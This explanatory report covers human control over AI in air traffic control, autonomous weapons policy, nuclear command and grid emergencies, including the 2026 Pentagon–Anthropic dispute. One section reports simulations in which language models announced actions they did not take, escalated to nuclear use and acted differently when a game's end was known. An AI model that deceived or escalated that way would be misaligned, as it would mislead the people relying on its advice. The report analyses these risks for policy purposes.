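Ground software such as SMART is assessed differently from equipment on aircraft. The FAA both regulates aviation and runs the American air traffic service, so its Air Traffic Organization assesses changes to its own systems. Staff describe the change, identify hazards, estimate the severity and likelihood of each, and decide how to reduce the risk. A separate FAA office oversees this work and must approve the safeguards for the most serious hazards.

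A planning tool that cannot send instructions to aircraft will probably be rated low-risk under this process, because controllers still keep aircraft apart. The FAA does not appear to have published its assessment of SMART. It has said publicly that the software is isolated from controllers' systems and that staff review its advice. These points support using SMART as an adviser, but they would not support letting it send instructions directly, since the controller's independent check is part of the reason the risk is low.

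### The Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev 154 from Moscow to Barcelona and a Boeing 757 freighter bound for Brussels were approaching each other at 36,000 feet over southern Germany. The Tupolev carried 69 people, most of them children, and the Boeing carried two. Skyguide, the Swiss air traffic service, controlled both aircraft from Zurich.

One controller was working two screens while a colleague rested, a practice that Skyguide's managers tolerated. Technicians had put the radar software into a reduced mode, which removed the visual warning of conflicts. They had also switched off the main telephone system, and the backup line was faulty. The controller was busy with a delayed Airbus and could not reach its destination airport by phone. A controller in Karlsruhe saw the danger and repeatedly tried to phone Zurich but could not get through.

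Both aircraft carried TCAS, a system that detects other aircraft by their radio transponders. When it predicts a collision, it issues a "resolution advisory", an instruction to climb or descend. The German accident investigators, who reported in 2004, established this sequence:

| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | Both TCAS units warn of nearby traffic |
| 43 | The controller tells the Tupolev to descend 1,000 feet |
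| 36 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend; the Boeing's crew obey |
| 29 | The controller repeats the instruction to the Tupolev, which is already descending |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew report a TCAS descent, but the controller misses the message |
| 8 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb faster |

The Tupolev's co-pilot pointed out the TCAS instruction to climb, but the crew kept following the controller's instructions. The controller had also told them the other aircraft was to their right, when it was coming from the left. The two aircraft collided at about 35,000 feet, killing everyone on both.

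The investigators gave two immediate causes. The controller noticed the conflict too late, and the Tupolev's crew descended against the TCAS instruction. But they also found that the rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. The Tupolev's operating manual treated the controller's instructions as the most important protection and TCAS as an extra. ICAO's procedures allowed pilots some judgement. A similar conflict of instructions had nearly caused a collision between two Japanese airliners in January 2001.

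In 2004 a man whose wife and children had died in the collision killed the controller. In 2007 a Swiss court convicted four Skyguide managers of negligent homicide. The convictions placed part of the legal blame on people who had organised the night shift and maintenance but had not given the fatal instruction.

### Why pilots follow the machine

In November 2003 ICAO made explicit that pilots must follow a resolution advisory immediately, even if it contradicts the controller, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. They must never manoeuvre in the direction opposite to the advisory. Once a pilot reports an advisory, the controller must stop trying to change that aircraft's path and is no longer responsible for separating it from other affected aircraft. That responsibility resumes when the aircraft returns to its clearance or receives a new one.

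The rule works because the two TCAS units coordinate by radio. At high altitude, an advisory typically comes about 35 seconds before the closest approach. If both crews react in 5 seconds, and one then climbs while the other descends, each at 1,500 feet a minute, each aircraft moves 750 feet in the remaining 30 seconds, adding 1,500 feet of separation. If one crew instead follows a controller's instruction to move in the same direction as the other aircraft, the manoeuvres add no separation. TCAS also updates aircraft positions about once a second, more often than a controller's radar, and the controller normally cannot see its advisories.

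Regulators could accept TCAS instructions taking precedence over a controller's because the system's task is very narrow. TCAS gives vertical instructions to avoid an aircraft that is seconds away, and does not control routes, landing order or delays. Published standards specify its behaviour, so investigators could work out what it should have done at Überlingen. Its developers had tested it in very large numbers of simulated encounters and years of airline service. The pilot still flies the manoeuvre and can refuse it if, for example, the aircraft is about to stall.

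Crews might still disobey TCAS after the rules changed, so engineers also had to design for that. TCAS could reverse its instructions when one aircraft moved the wrong way, but at Überlingen the two aircraft were too close in height to trigger the reversal. A later version, which became compulsory on airliners in Europe in 2015, detects this situation better.

Some of the original conditions have since loosened. On certain Airbus aircraft, the autopilot can fly the manoeuvre while the pilot watches, ready to disconnect it. TCAS uses rules that engineers wrote by hand, but a newer system, ACAS Xa, takes its advice from a table that a computer calculated by optimising over modelled encounters. In 2023, EASA proposed allowing ACAS Xa in European airspace. The table is harder to read than the rules, but it is fixed, and engineers can test it exhaustively against a specification. The narrow task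 and predictable behaviour therefore seem to matter more than whether the pilot flies the manoeuvre.

The case for letting an AI overrule a controller is much weaker when the AI manages a whole sector. It would have to weigh weather, fuel, delays and dozens of aircraft, and nobody could specify the right answer for every combination. There would also usually be minutes to decide, so a controller could refuse the AI's plan without putting two aircraft on a collision course.

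## What limits apply to AI in weapons and military command?

The law of war applies to every attack, whatever software is used, but no treaty or American statute requires a person to approve each shot by an autonomous weapon. The main American limit is a Defense Department directive that calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" and lets the department decide what is appropriate. President Trump ordered a revision in June 2026, but the department does not appear to have published one as of early December. A bill in Congress would put some of the directive's requirements into law, but it expires on 3 January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

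### Which weapons Directive 3000.09 covers

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, replaced a 2012 version. It classifies weapons by whether the weapon or an operator selects the target. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected, though it may track and rank them and time the shot.

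If an officer sees six tanks on a road and sends a drone to attack them, the drone is semi-autonomous, because that formation counts as a specific group of targets. If the officer instead tells it to search a valley for half an hour and attack any tank of that model, the drone is autonomous, because a type of target does not count as a specific group.

The directive leaves out cyber capabilities, unarmed vehicles, mines and anything that is not a weapon system, so it does not cover software that disconnects hacked computers at a headquarters. Targeting software such as Maven is harder to classify. If an officer picks a building from a list that AI has ranked, the missile that hits it is at most semi-autonomous, however much the list influenced the choice. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes treating the whole chain of software from sensor to strike as a weapon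 system in its own right.

### Two reviews and several ways around them

An autonomous weapon normally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before forces receive it. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The official responsible for research joins them for the first, and the official responsible for acquisition joins them for the second.

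At the first review, the officials check that the design allows for human judgement, accounts for risks to people and things that are not targets, and keeps each engagement within the time and area the commander intends. A weapon that cannot stay within those limits must end the engagement or prompt the operator for more input. At the second review, they check that realistic tests, including tests against an enemy trying to defeat the weapon, have shown that it meets these requirements. Lawyers review the weapon at both stages.

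The main exemption from the review covers weapons that a person supervises and that defend bases, ships or vehicles against objects arriving too fast or in too great a number for people to handle. The Phalanx gun and Patriot's automatic mode would probably qualify. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review for urgent military need.

A modified weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, targets or surroundings "substantially differ" from those already approved. The directive does not define how much retraining counts as a substantial difference, but it requires tests after changes to confirm that critical safety features still work. The North American grid standards do not clearly require such tests for a retrained model.

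### What "appropriate levels of human judgment" leaves open

The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise appropriate levels of human judgement "over the use of force", but it does not say that they must approve each target. An officer who chose the valley, the half hour and the model of tank for a drone's attack may have exercised enough judgement without seeing the tank it destroys.

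American diplomats defended this flexibility in a 2018 paper for United Nations talks, arguing that no fixed level of human judgement suits every weapon and situation. They had a point, because requiring a person to approve each target would work for a planned strike on a building but would leave a ship defenceless against a missile that arrives in 31 seconds.

Human Rights Watch (2023) acknowledged the value of the phrase but criticised the department for again failing to clarify it. The Arms Control Association made the same complaint. One reviewer could decide that setting the drone's search area is enough, while another could insist that an operator see live video before it fires, and neither would contradict the text. The department could keep the flexibility and still define the phrase for each class of weapon, for example by setting the longest time a weapon may search without a new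 order.

The department's plans make the ambiguity more important. In April 2026 it revised its targeting doctrine without announcing the change. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story, the new text describes a future shift from systems in which a human initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It also states that the speed of future war may require completely autonomous systems. The text calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but does not provide them.

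A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. This is compatible with the doctrine, which describes a possible future. But the directive would not stop the department from changing this practice if the new systems passed review.

### What the June 2026 memorandum changed

Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on 5 June. It gives the defense secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09 and requires a review every year after that. The update must ensure that AI systems respect the chain of command.

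Three months after the deadline, the 2023 version of the directive still appears to be the only public one. A 2023 law requires the department to tell the congressional defence committees within 30 days of changing it, so lawmakers may learn of a revision before the public does. The memorandum also requires a classified annex, which could add limits or permissions.

The memorandum makes commanders and agency heads "responsible and accountable". The Council on Foreign Relations points out that this places accountability inside the military chain of command and not with an outside regulator. The obligations listed in the clause concern free speech, ideological bias, surveillance and civil liberties, so it adds little about who is accountable when software selects the wrong target. The directive and ordinary military law would have to cover that.

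The memorandum has a stricter rule for suppliers. Agencies must ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can disable, degrade or materially modify an AI system without the government's knowledge and approval if forces depend on that system. The White House's *Fact Sheet* presents this rule as protection for troops who need the system to work at critical moments.

That concern is legitimate, because a commander cannot plan around software that a company might switch off. Security agencies similarly advise grid operators to keep control over when a vendor's AI is on. But The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands* notes that a company could not withdraw a deployed model even if it had safety concerns. If a developer discovered that its latest update confused ambulances with troop carriers, it could warn officials but would need their agreement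 to withdraw the update. The rule therefore works well only if the department has staff who can judge such a warning quickly.

### The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic

The memorandum followed a conflict over whether a supplier may set limits on military AI. Anthropic had provided its model Claude for classified work on terms that barred its use for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. The Government Accountability Office (GAO, 2026), which audits the government for Congress, reports that in January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a strategy calling for models without usage rules that might limit lawful military applications. The department asked Anthropic to accept all lawful uses, and the company refused.

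On 27 February Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, allowing up to six months for a phase-out. The same day, Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk, a label normally used for suppliers that a foreign enemy might exploit. Anthropic sued in March. A federal judge in California blocked the measures later that month, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate designation made under a different law.

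The Pentagon argued that decisions about lawful military operations belong to elected leaders and the officers they appoint. It said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons without human involvement, and that it would not let a company dictate how it makes operational decisions. The company does not answer for a failed operation, and soldiers could die if the company refused permission during an operation.

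Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed that the military makes military decisions. He objected to fully autonomous weapons because he considered existing models too unreliable to run them. He said such weapons might one day be necessary and that the company had offered to help with research on making them more reliable. On surveillance, he argued that AI can assemble scattered, legally available data into a detailed picture of a person's life, and that the law had not yet adapted to this.

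The Pentagon has the better claim to make the decision, because voters can remove a government but not a company's executives. The Pentagon could accept Anthropic's claim about reliability without giving the company a veto. "All lawful uses" is a weak limit on weapons, because American law doesn't ban autonomous weapons. In practice the limit would be Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon can rewrite itself.

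OpenAI's agreement with the department has the same weakness. Under its published terms, the department will not use the AI to independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. If none of these requires human control of a particular weapon, the clause does not apply.

In May the department announced agreements with eight AI companies for its classified networks. One supplier's limits have little effect once the department can buy from others. The memorandum, issued a month later, directed agencies to end contracts with companies that show a repeated pattern of conduct inconsistent with its policies, but allowed waivers of up to a year. The Council on Foreign Relations thinks this targets companies that repeatedly limit the government's use of their technology, and reports that many see it as a response to Anthropic. The text does not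 mention usage limits, so its effect on companies that set them depends largely on how officials apply it.

### How well the Pentagon follows its own guidelines

If suppliers cannot set limits, the department's own safeguards matter more. GAO reported on them on 14 October 2026. It surveyed ten officials, each involved with a different AI project, including software that identifies targets or supports tactical decisions. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), an NPR story:

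- six officials said their teams had identified risks in using the project in operations
- four said the project's requirements were not aligned with the department's six tenets for responsible AI
- three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the project after deployment

Most had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets, and some of the projects were at an early stage. Finding risks can also be a sign of careful work. The three answers about monitoring are more worrying, because a team that doesn't plan for monitoring from the start may not collect the data it needs. But ten projects are under 3% of the 378 AI uses the department had counted by February, so the survey can't establish how common these problems are.

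The Pentagon's AI oversight office had filled only three of its ten posts by February and did not expect to fill the rest. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) also reports that 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's plan for responsible AI were unfinished in April, and that the council coordinating the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025.

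The tenets come from a 2021 memo, and Alissa Czyz, who directed the GAO review, told NPR that they are not a formal instruction. But Directive 3000.09 requires AI in weapons to be consistent with the plan for implementing the tenets. Reviewers must check this, although 45% of the plan is unfinished.

The Pentagon agreed to give the council a clear charter and to address the staffing gap, but had done neither by 22 October. Hegseth has argued that moving too slowly endangers national security more than "imperfect alignment" does. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University told Military Times that responsible AI is the same as AI that works in operations, because troops learn from testing what a system can and can't do. Getting software six months earlier is of little benefit to a unit that discovers in combat that the software mistakes tractors for tanks.

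### What the Senate committee wants to write into law

The Senate Armed Services Committee put rules on autonomous weapons into its draft of the fiscal 2027 defence authorisation bill, finished on 10 June. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the draft keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but specifies what a weapon must have. The committee largely supports autonomous weapons and wants the department to "maximize uses" of the technology.

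| Subject | Directive 3000.09 | Senate committee's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Supervision | Needed for the main exemption; other weapons may work without it | Systems must allow it |
| Stopping the weapon | Clear procedures to deactivate functions | Methods to intervene or terminate |
| Manual fallback | No specific rule | Fail-safe mechanisms that enable manual control |
| Records | Technology and data that staff can audit | Records of the data and logic behind target selection |
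| Failures | Monitoring of each system | A repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses |
| Nuclear launch | No specific rule | AI may not make the decision |
| Who can change the rules | The department | Congress |

The rule on supervision could have the greatest effect. Armed forces want autonomous drones partly because an enemy can jam the radio link to an operator, but the operator cannot supervise a drone without that link. The rule changes little if "allow for supervision" means only that the drone must have a radio, but if the link must work throughout the attack, drones could not attack while jammed, which is one of the main reasons for building them.

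After a wrong strike, the records would let investigators see which data led the targeting software to the target and compare that with what the officer saw. The repository would let units learn from each other's near misses, even if the military kept the entries secret.

The draft would make the Pentagon's office for operational testing responsible for testing these systems, but the administration has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds. Legal requirements for realistic tests would have little effect if the office could not afford to run them.

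The text largely follows a bill by two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it. It also includes much of the U.S. Senate's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (2026), which Mark Kelly introduced on 4 June.

The rules have so far passed only a committee vote, 18 to 9. A motion to begin Senate debate on the full bill received 50 votes to 46 on 14 July, short of the 60 needed. The House passed its own defence bill, H.R. 8800, by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July. *Defense Readout* (2026), a November briefing from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, reports that committee staff are negotiating a compromise that could keep, weaken or drop the Senate's rules.

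It is unclear whether Congress will approve the Senate's proposal for a command for robotic and autonomous systems, which resembles the Autonomous Warfare Command that the Pentagon plans. Support for including it in the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) looked tenuous in early December, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*. Senator Tim Kaine told the publication that he expected Congress to settle the bill at the same time as defence spending, and temporary funding runs out on 11 December.

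If Congress does not finish by 3 January, work starts again under the Democrats, who won both chambers in November. Reed, who co-wrote the rules, is in line to chair the Senate committee. So the rules would probably return, although Trump could veto the bill containing them.

### Nuclear weapons

Governments have made clearer promises about AI in nuclear command than about any other military use of AI. In its 2022 nuclear policy review, the United States said it would keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to start or end nuclear use. Britain and France made similar commitments that year. On 16 November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Peru and affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

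The statement with China matters because it was the first of its kind between the two countries, but it is a single sentence with no definitions or means of checking compliance. It also covers less than the American policy of 2022, which extends to "informing" a decision and so includes the warning that an attack is under way. Human control over the decision alone could mean that a president presses a button because software has reported 200 incoming missiles.

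An intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to arrive, and detecting and assessing it takes up part of that time, so a president might have ten minutes or less to decide. In 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported American missiles that did not exist. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because a real attack was unlikely to start with only a handful of missiles. A promise to keep humans in control of only the final decision would not ensure that someone like Petrov still assesses the warnings.

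American policy may also have weakened in June 2026, when NSPM-11 rescinded Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI and national security "and associated guidance". The rescission apparently covered the memorandum's accompanying framework, which barred agencies from removing the human from the actions described in the 2022 policy. NSPM-11's public text does not mention nuclear weapons, but its classified annex may contain a replacement for the framework. Separately, Congress declared in late 2024 that American policy is that AI should not compromise the principle of positive human action in carrying out a president's nuclear orders.

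The Senate committee's draft would make part of this binding by banning AI from deciding to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. AI could still help choose nuclear targets, which a separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would prohibit. The ban as described also does not cover early warning.

### Language models as commanders in simulated crises

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three language models lead rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises, which ran for 329 turns in total. The models were GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

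At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. Full strategic attacks occurred only rarely. No model chose to give in or withdraw, though they sometimes reduced the level of violence. Threats more often led the opponent to escalate than to comply. The models also announced actions they did not intend to take.

GPT-5.2 was restrained in open-ended games and usually lost them, but it escalated much further in games with a known final turn. Tests without a deadline would have made it look cautious. Armed forces that use a model for advice would therefore need to test it under many versions of the same crisis.

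The results don't predict what a model would do in a real war. The games offered nuclear options and rewarded gains in territory, and the models may have treated them as games. Payne did not have human teams play the same crises, so nobody knows how often people would have used nuclear weapons under these rules. Companies have since released much more capable models.

In an earlier experiment, *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Max Lamparth and colleagues gave teams of national security experts, 214 people in all, a fictional crisis between the United States and China and had language models simulate the same teams. The humans and models agreed on much of the overall approach but differed significantly on individual actions. The models' choices hardly changed when the researchers described every player as a pacifist, or as an aggressive sociopath. Real teams like these would surely behave differently,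 so such simulations are a poor guide to how a particular enemy would act.

No government is known to let a language model command forces in a crisis. A more immediate danger is the "triage trap" described earlier, which would arise if a commander asked a model for options and the model left out withdrawal or ranked it last.

### Talks at the United Nations

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. Decisions need consensus, so one government can block them. In 2023 the members asked a group of experts to draft elements of a possible agreement and report to the convention's review conference in November 2026. They did not decide whether the agreement would be binding.

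The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes that a growing number of states and organisations want regulation or a ban. In September 2025, 42 states said the group's draft was a sufficient basis for negotiations. The draft would require "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which is open to much the same criticism as the American phrase. Later that year, more than 150 states supported a General Assembly resolution on the subject, while the United States and Russia voted against it.

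The International Committee of the Red Cross has proposed more exact rules. They would ban autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently predict, and any designed to attack people. They would limit the rest by type of target, duration, area and scale, keep them away from civilians, and require that a person be able to supervise and switch them off. These rules might allow the drone searching a valley for tanks, but would ban it if it were designed to attack soldiers.

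The United States has argued that the existing law of war is enough and prefers non-binding commitments. Russia also opposes a new treaty, and India considers one premature. They argue that the law already forbids indiscriminate attacks with any weapon, and that precise autonomous weapons might harm fewer civilians. Supporters of a treaty answer that existing law sets the result commanders must achieve but not how much they must know or control when a machine picks the target.

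China has said it supports a ban, but it defines an unacceptable weapon very narrowly. The weapon must be lethal, act with no human intervention at any point, be impossible to stop once started, be indiscriminate, and be able to learn in ways that exceed human expectations. The ban would therefore not cover a weapon with a working off-switch, and few armed forces would want a weapon they couldn't turn off.

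No treaty specifically on autonomous weapons was in force in early December 2026. The review conference could at most adopt a new protocol or open the way to negotiating one. Under the convention, a protocol takes effect six months after 20 states have consented to it, and binds only those that consent. Apart from the general law of war, national policy will remain the main limit on autonomous weapons for some time.

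## Should some decisions be closed to AI, or should its limits depend on performance?

People should keep making the decisions about who bears a loss, such as which districts lose power first or whom an army may attack, however good AI becomes at making them. The limits on an AI that carries out these decisions can reasonably depend on its record, provided that people can measure that record and take the job back. Requiring human approval for every action can itself cause deaths, but mainly in a few very fast tasks such as missile defence.

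People who work on these systems disagree about whether any decisions should be closed to AI. Some would close certain decisions permanently. Others would grant AI authority one function at a time and withdraw it if performance falls. A third group argues that waiting for a person to decide can mean losing a battle or a network. Most people's views vary with the decision in question.

### Closing a decision whatever the record

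The risk of irreversible harm is a reason for care, but it does not by itself justify closing decisions to AI, though supporters of doing so often start from it. Soldiers and controllers make irreversible mistakes too, and a person is not always the more careful choice.

Responsibility is a stronger reason to close some decisions to AI. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that fighting justly requires someone who can fairly be held responsible for each death, and that nobody can be when a truly autonomous weapon kills. Its programmers may have warned that it could choose badly, the commander could not predict its choice, and punishing a machine makes no sense. The law could hold the commander responsible anyway, but Sparrow thought it unfair to blame officers for choices they did not control. This objection would remain even if the weapons became more accurate.

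Jan Kulveit and colleagues gave a different reason in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). Institutions serve people partly because they depend on people's work and consent. As AI takes over the work, people could lose that leverage without deciding to give it up, and might not be able to get it back. The argument is speculative for whole societies, but a small version already applies to a utility that closes a power station because its AI controller seems to have made the station unnecessary.

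*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, urges caution over autonomous weapons on more practical grounds. A targeting model trained in one place may make errors with high confidence in another, enemies will try to deceive it, and human supervisors under pressure start to rubber-stamp its decisions. These are good reasons to keep such weapons out of service now. But better testing could weaken these reasons, so anyone who wants a permanent ban, like the proposed one on AI launching nuclear weapons, also needs a reason like Sparrow's.

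### Granting authority by performance

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, has long argued that armed forces should be allowed to use autonomous weapons if the weapons follow the law of war better than soldiers do. Soldiers sometimes shoot out of fear, anger or revenge, which need not affect a machine. Arkin supported a moratorium until the weapons could meet that standard, so a limit based on performance can be stricter than existing law.

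Self-driving cars are the usual comparison. Mills (2026) reports in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that supporters think people should drive much less once statistics show that the cars are safer than human drivers. Driving suits this approach because it produces a lot of evidence. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND calculated in 2016 that cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they were at least as safe as American drivers. A large robotaxi company can cover that distance in a few years. A grid operator might see one near-collapse in a decade, which is far too little evidence to judge an AI by.

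### When waiting for a person costs lives

The case against human approval is clearest where an enemy determines how quickly defenders must act. The Cipher Brief's *The Limits of Human Oversight at Machine Speed*, an opinion article, cites an industry tracker of the average time between the publication of a software flaw and the first known attack that uses it. The average fell below a year around 2021, below a month in 2025 and below a day in 2026. If staff need four hours to review a repair, the review takes up less than 1% of a month-long gap but a sixth of a one-day gap. If the gap is only an hour, the attack comes before they finish.

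Review is often not the slowest step, though. A power company may have to wait for a planned shutdown before it can install the repair, so removing the reviewer would save little time.

The article also argues that a reviewer who redoes the AI's work cancels most of the gain in speed, while one who does not redo it adds little protection. One of its examples, which does not involve AI, is Microsoft's use of engineers in China to maintain American government systems. Microsoft hired "digital escorts" in the United States to enter the engineers' changes, but the escorts often did not understand what they were entering.

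But checking can be much easier than doing the work. An engineer can simulate in seconds whether a switching plan overloads a line, without having to work out the plan again. The dilemma is more serious for targeting, where a proper check requires the same intelligence that the software used. The Cipher Brief recommends either slowing or narrowing the system until people can properly review its output, or admitting that it is autonomous. In the second case, responsibility would fall more heavily on the developers, testers, commanders and policymakers who decided what it could do. This partly answers Sparrow, since those people had some control, though not over the particular choice.

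In *Lucy in the Chocolate Factory*, Hill and Gerras, who teach at the US Army War College, predict how officers will behave when software proposes targets faster than they can check them. Suppose a target appears every 20 seconds and a proper check takes a minute. After an hour, an officer has checked 60 of 180 targets. To clear the queue, the officer can approve targets in groups, accept them without checking, or change the software's settings so that fewer appear. In all three cases, the software's output effectively determines the decision, while the organisation still claims that a person decides. Hill and Gerras conclude that AI able to kill without human approval is probably inevitable.

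Their argument relies on psychology and a few reported cases, and includes no measurements of such a queue. It also assumes that the pace is fixed. This is true in missile defence, because the enemy chooses when to fire, but in a bombing campaign the attacker can usually let the queue wait.

General Michael Guetlein, who manages Golden Dome, the planned American missile shield, said in September 2026 that people could approve everything in peacetime and that the system could automate more as a threat accelerated. In *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire*, Gopalaswamy and Dant (2026) support the programme and agree that nobody could decide each shot against hundreds of missiles. They object that Guetlein did not explain who decides that the threat has accelerated, or what happens if an enemy learns how to trigger the increase in automation.

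Gopalaswamy and Dant want people to write the rules in advance and rehearse them. Their model is Israel's civil defence, where a radar detection can set off a public warning in seconds without approval. The comparison favours automation slightly too much, because a false warning sends people to a shelter, while a false interception might destroy another country's space rocket.

They also cite a drone attack that killed three American soldiers in Jordan in January 2024. The drone arrived as a friendly one was returning, and nobody fired an interceptor. People failed in this case, but an automatic defence would also have had to tell the two drones apart and might have shot down the wrong one.

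### The November 2026 dispute

Leaders of AI companies argued about much larger handovers in November 2026. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote on 22 November that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI had said earlier that month that curing cancer in exchange for losing all agency and control would be "a terrible sales pitch", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*.

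On 25 November, Mills reported that some employees at Anthropic thought humanity would, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Mills also quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had said in February that people would want to leave decisions to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases".

Amodei called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. In his reply, which NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* printed in full, he distinguishes AI that governs society from AI that completes a task. He opposes letting AI govern society, even if it would govern better, because he thinks efficiency does not justify giving up legitimacy or self-determination. He opposes autocracy for the same reason.

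Amodei called his view "mixed" on tasks such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. He expected automation to save many lives, but wanted caution or limits where AI builds its own successors, displaces workers too quickly or does safety research that people cannot verify. He also thought people might prefer to keep some activities for themselves. He accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control while selling similar products. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* that Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, sided with him.

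All these executives sell competing products, and Anthropic had gone public only a week earlier, so their statements are partly marketing. Amodei did not address his February remark in the reply. The remark and the reply are compatible if he meant tasks, but running a power grid is a life-critical task, and he offers no general rule for tasks.

*Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) draws a more practical distinction, between control and oversight. Control happens before or during an action, as when an operator blocks a command to a breaker. Oversight means setting policy or reviewing actions afterwards. A company can promise "human control" but provide only a monthly review, so a useful promise would specify which of the two the company will provide.

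### Two proposals for critical infrastructure

Mark Bailey, who teaches at the National Intelligence University, proposes four safeguards in HSToday's *Critical Infrastructure and the AI Control Problem*. In one of his examples, an unprecedented heat wave or false data leads a model to calculate that cutting off a region is the best option, even though doing so sets off further failures.

- **Redundancy:** AI adds to traditional controls and does not replace them. Operators keep manual overrides, independent monitoring and a clear fallback.
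- **Adversarial testing:** Teams attack the system with false data, rare events and extreme cases before a real enemy or storm does.
- **Records:** Logs show what the system did and, as far as possible, why. Staff review failures to find the blind spot behind them.
- **Institutional oversight:** Regulators treat AI in infrastructure as high-risk, with standards, reporting and compliance checks like those for nuclear plants and aviation.

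Bailey lists no decisions that AI may never make. He considers perfect control unattainable and aims for systems that limit the damage and recover quickly. This approach is sound, and its safeguards reinforce one another, since a test that finds a blind spot is of little use without a fallback. But the column gives no thresholds, test intervals or time limits. Bailey also asks that human judgement be able to override machine speed "when it matters", which is impossible when a grid has five seconds left. In those cases, his independent monitoring would have to replace human override and act automatically.

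Sharma and Pursiainen go further in drawing the boundary, with four arrangements that range from full automation to human command. They write about embodied AI, which acts through a physical machine such as a drone that inspects pylons. They argue that AI copes with variation that resembles its training data, but that a crisis can combine failures in ways nobody modelled, and that more advanced technology will not remove such surprises. They would therefore let machines act alone on routine or very fast tasks, and give people more control as events become less familiar and mistakes more serious.

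They recommend that in normal conditions people supervise the machines that inspect energy equipment or approve their actions, and that people command the machines in a large outage. In space, where signals arrive late, AI may run routine operations alone. Wherever AI has more autonomy, people must be able to monitor it, interrupt it and take control in time.

The main weakness is that their criteria can conflict, and they do not rank them. Cutting off customers to stop a cascade is extremely urgent, which favours automation, but very harmful if the decision is wrong, which favours human approval. A person or system must also detect when conditions have become unfamiliar, and a model operating outside its training range may fail to do so.

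The paper also doesn't show that people would handle the surprise better. It acknowledges that stress narrows people's attention and makes them misjudge more often. It favours people because they can interpret an unfamiliar situation, improvise and make moral choices. That is plausible, but the paper has no experiments comparing people with AI.

### Three decisions

| Decision | If closed to AI | If AI earns authority | If speed comes first |
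|---|---|---|---|
| Shedding load from a city district | A person chooses the district | AI chooses after succeeding in drills and simulations | Automatic cuts before the grid collapses |
| Separating two aircraft | A controller gives every instruction | AI starts with quiet sectors | AI acts when the controller is overloaded |
| Cutting a military unit off an attacked network | An officer decides | AI isolates the kinds of machine it has judged well | AI cuts the connection at once |

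When grid frequency collapses, relays already cut off customers automatically, and few people want to change that. The disagreement is about slower emergencies. In the Texas freeze of February 2021, staff at the grid operator ordered utilities to cut off customers as power stations failed. This stopped the fall in frequency less than five minutes before more generators could have disconnected automatically.

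But the utilities also cut power to gas facilities that supplied the power stations, because many of those sites were not on the lists of critical customers. Software using the same lists would also have cut off those sites, and done so faster.

An AI system's good record cannot determine who should lose power. Suppose a city must cut 50 MW on ten winter evenings. A rota of ten districts would cut each district once, while software that minimises the number of customers affected might cut the same thinly populated district every time. Each method meets its own goal, and choosing between the goals is a small act of government in Amodei's sense. A regulator or elected body should therefore choose the rota, and software can carry it out. Even a temporary outage could kill a patient on a home ventilator, so the people who write the rota must also decide whom to exempt.

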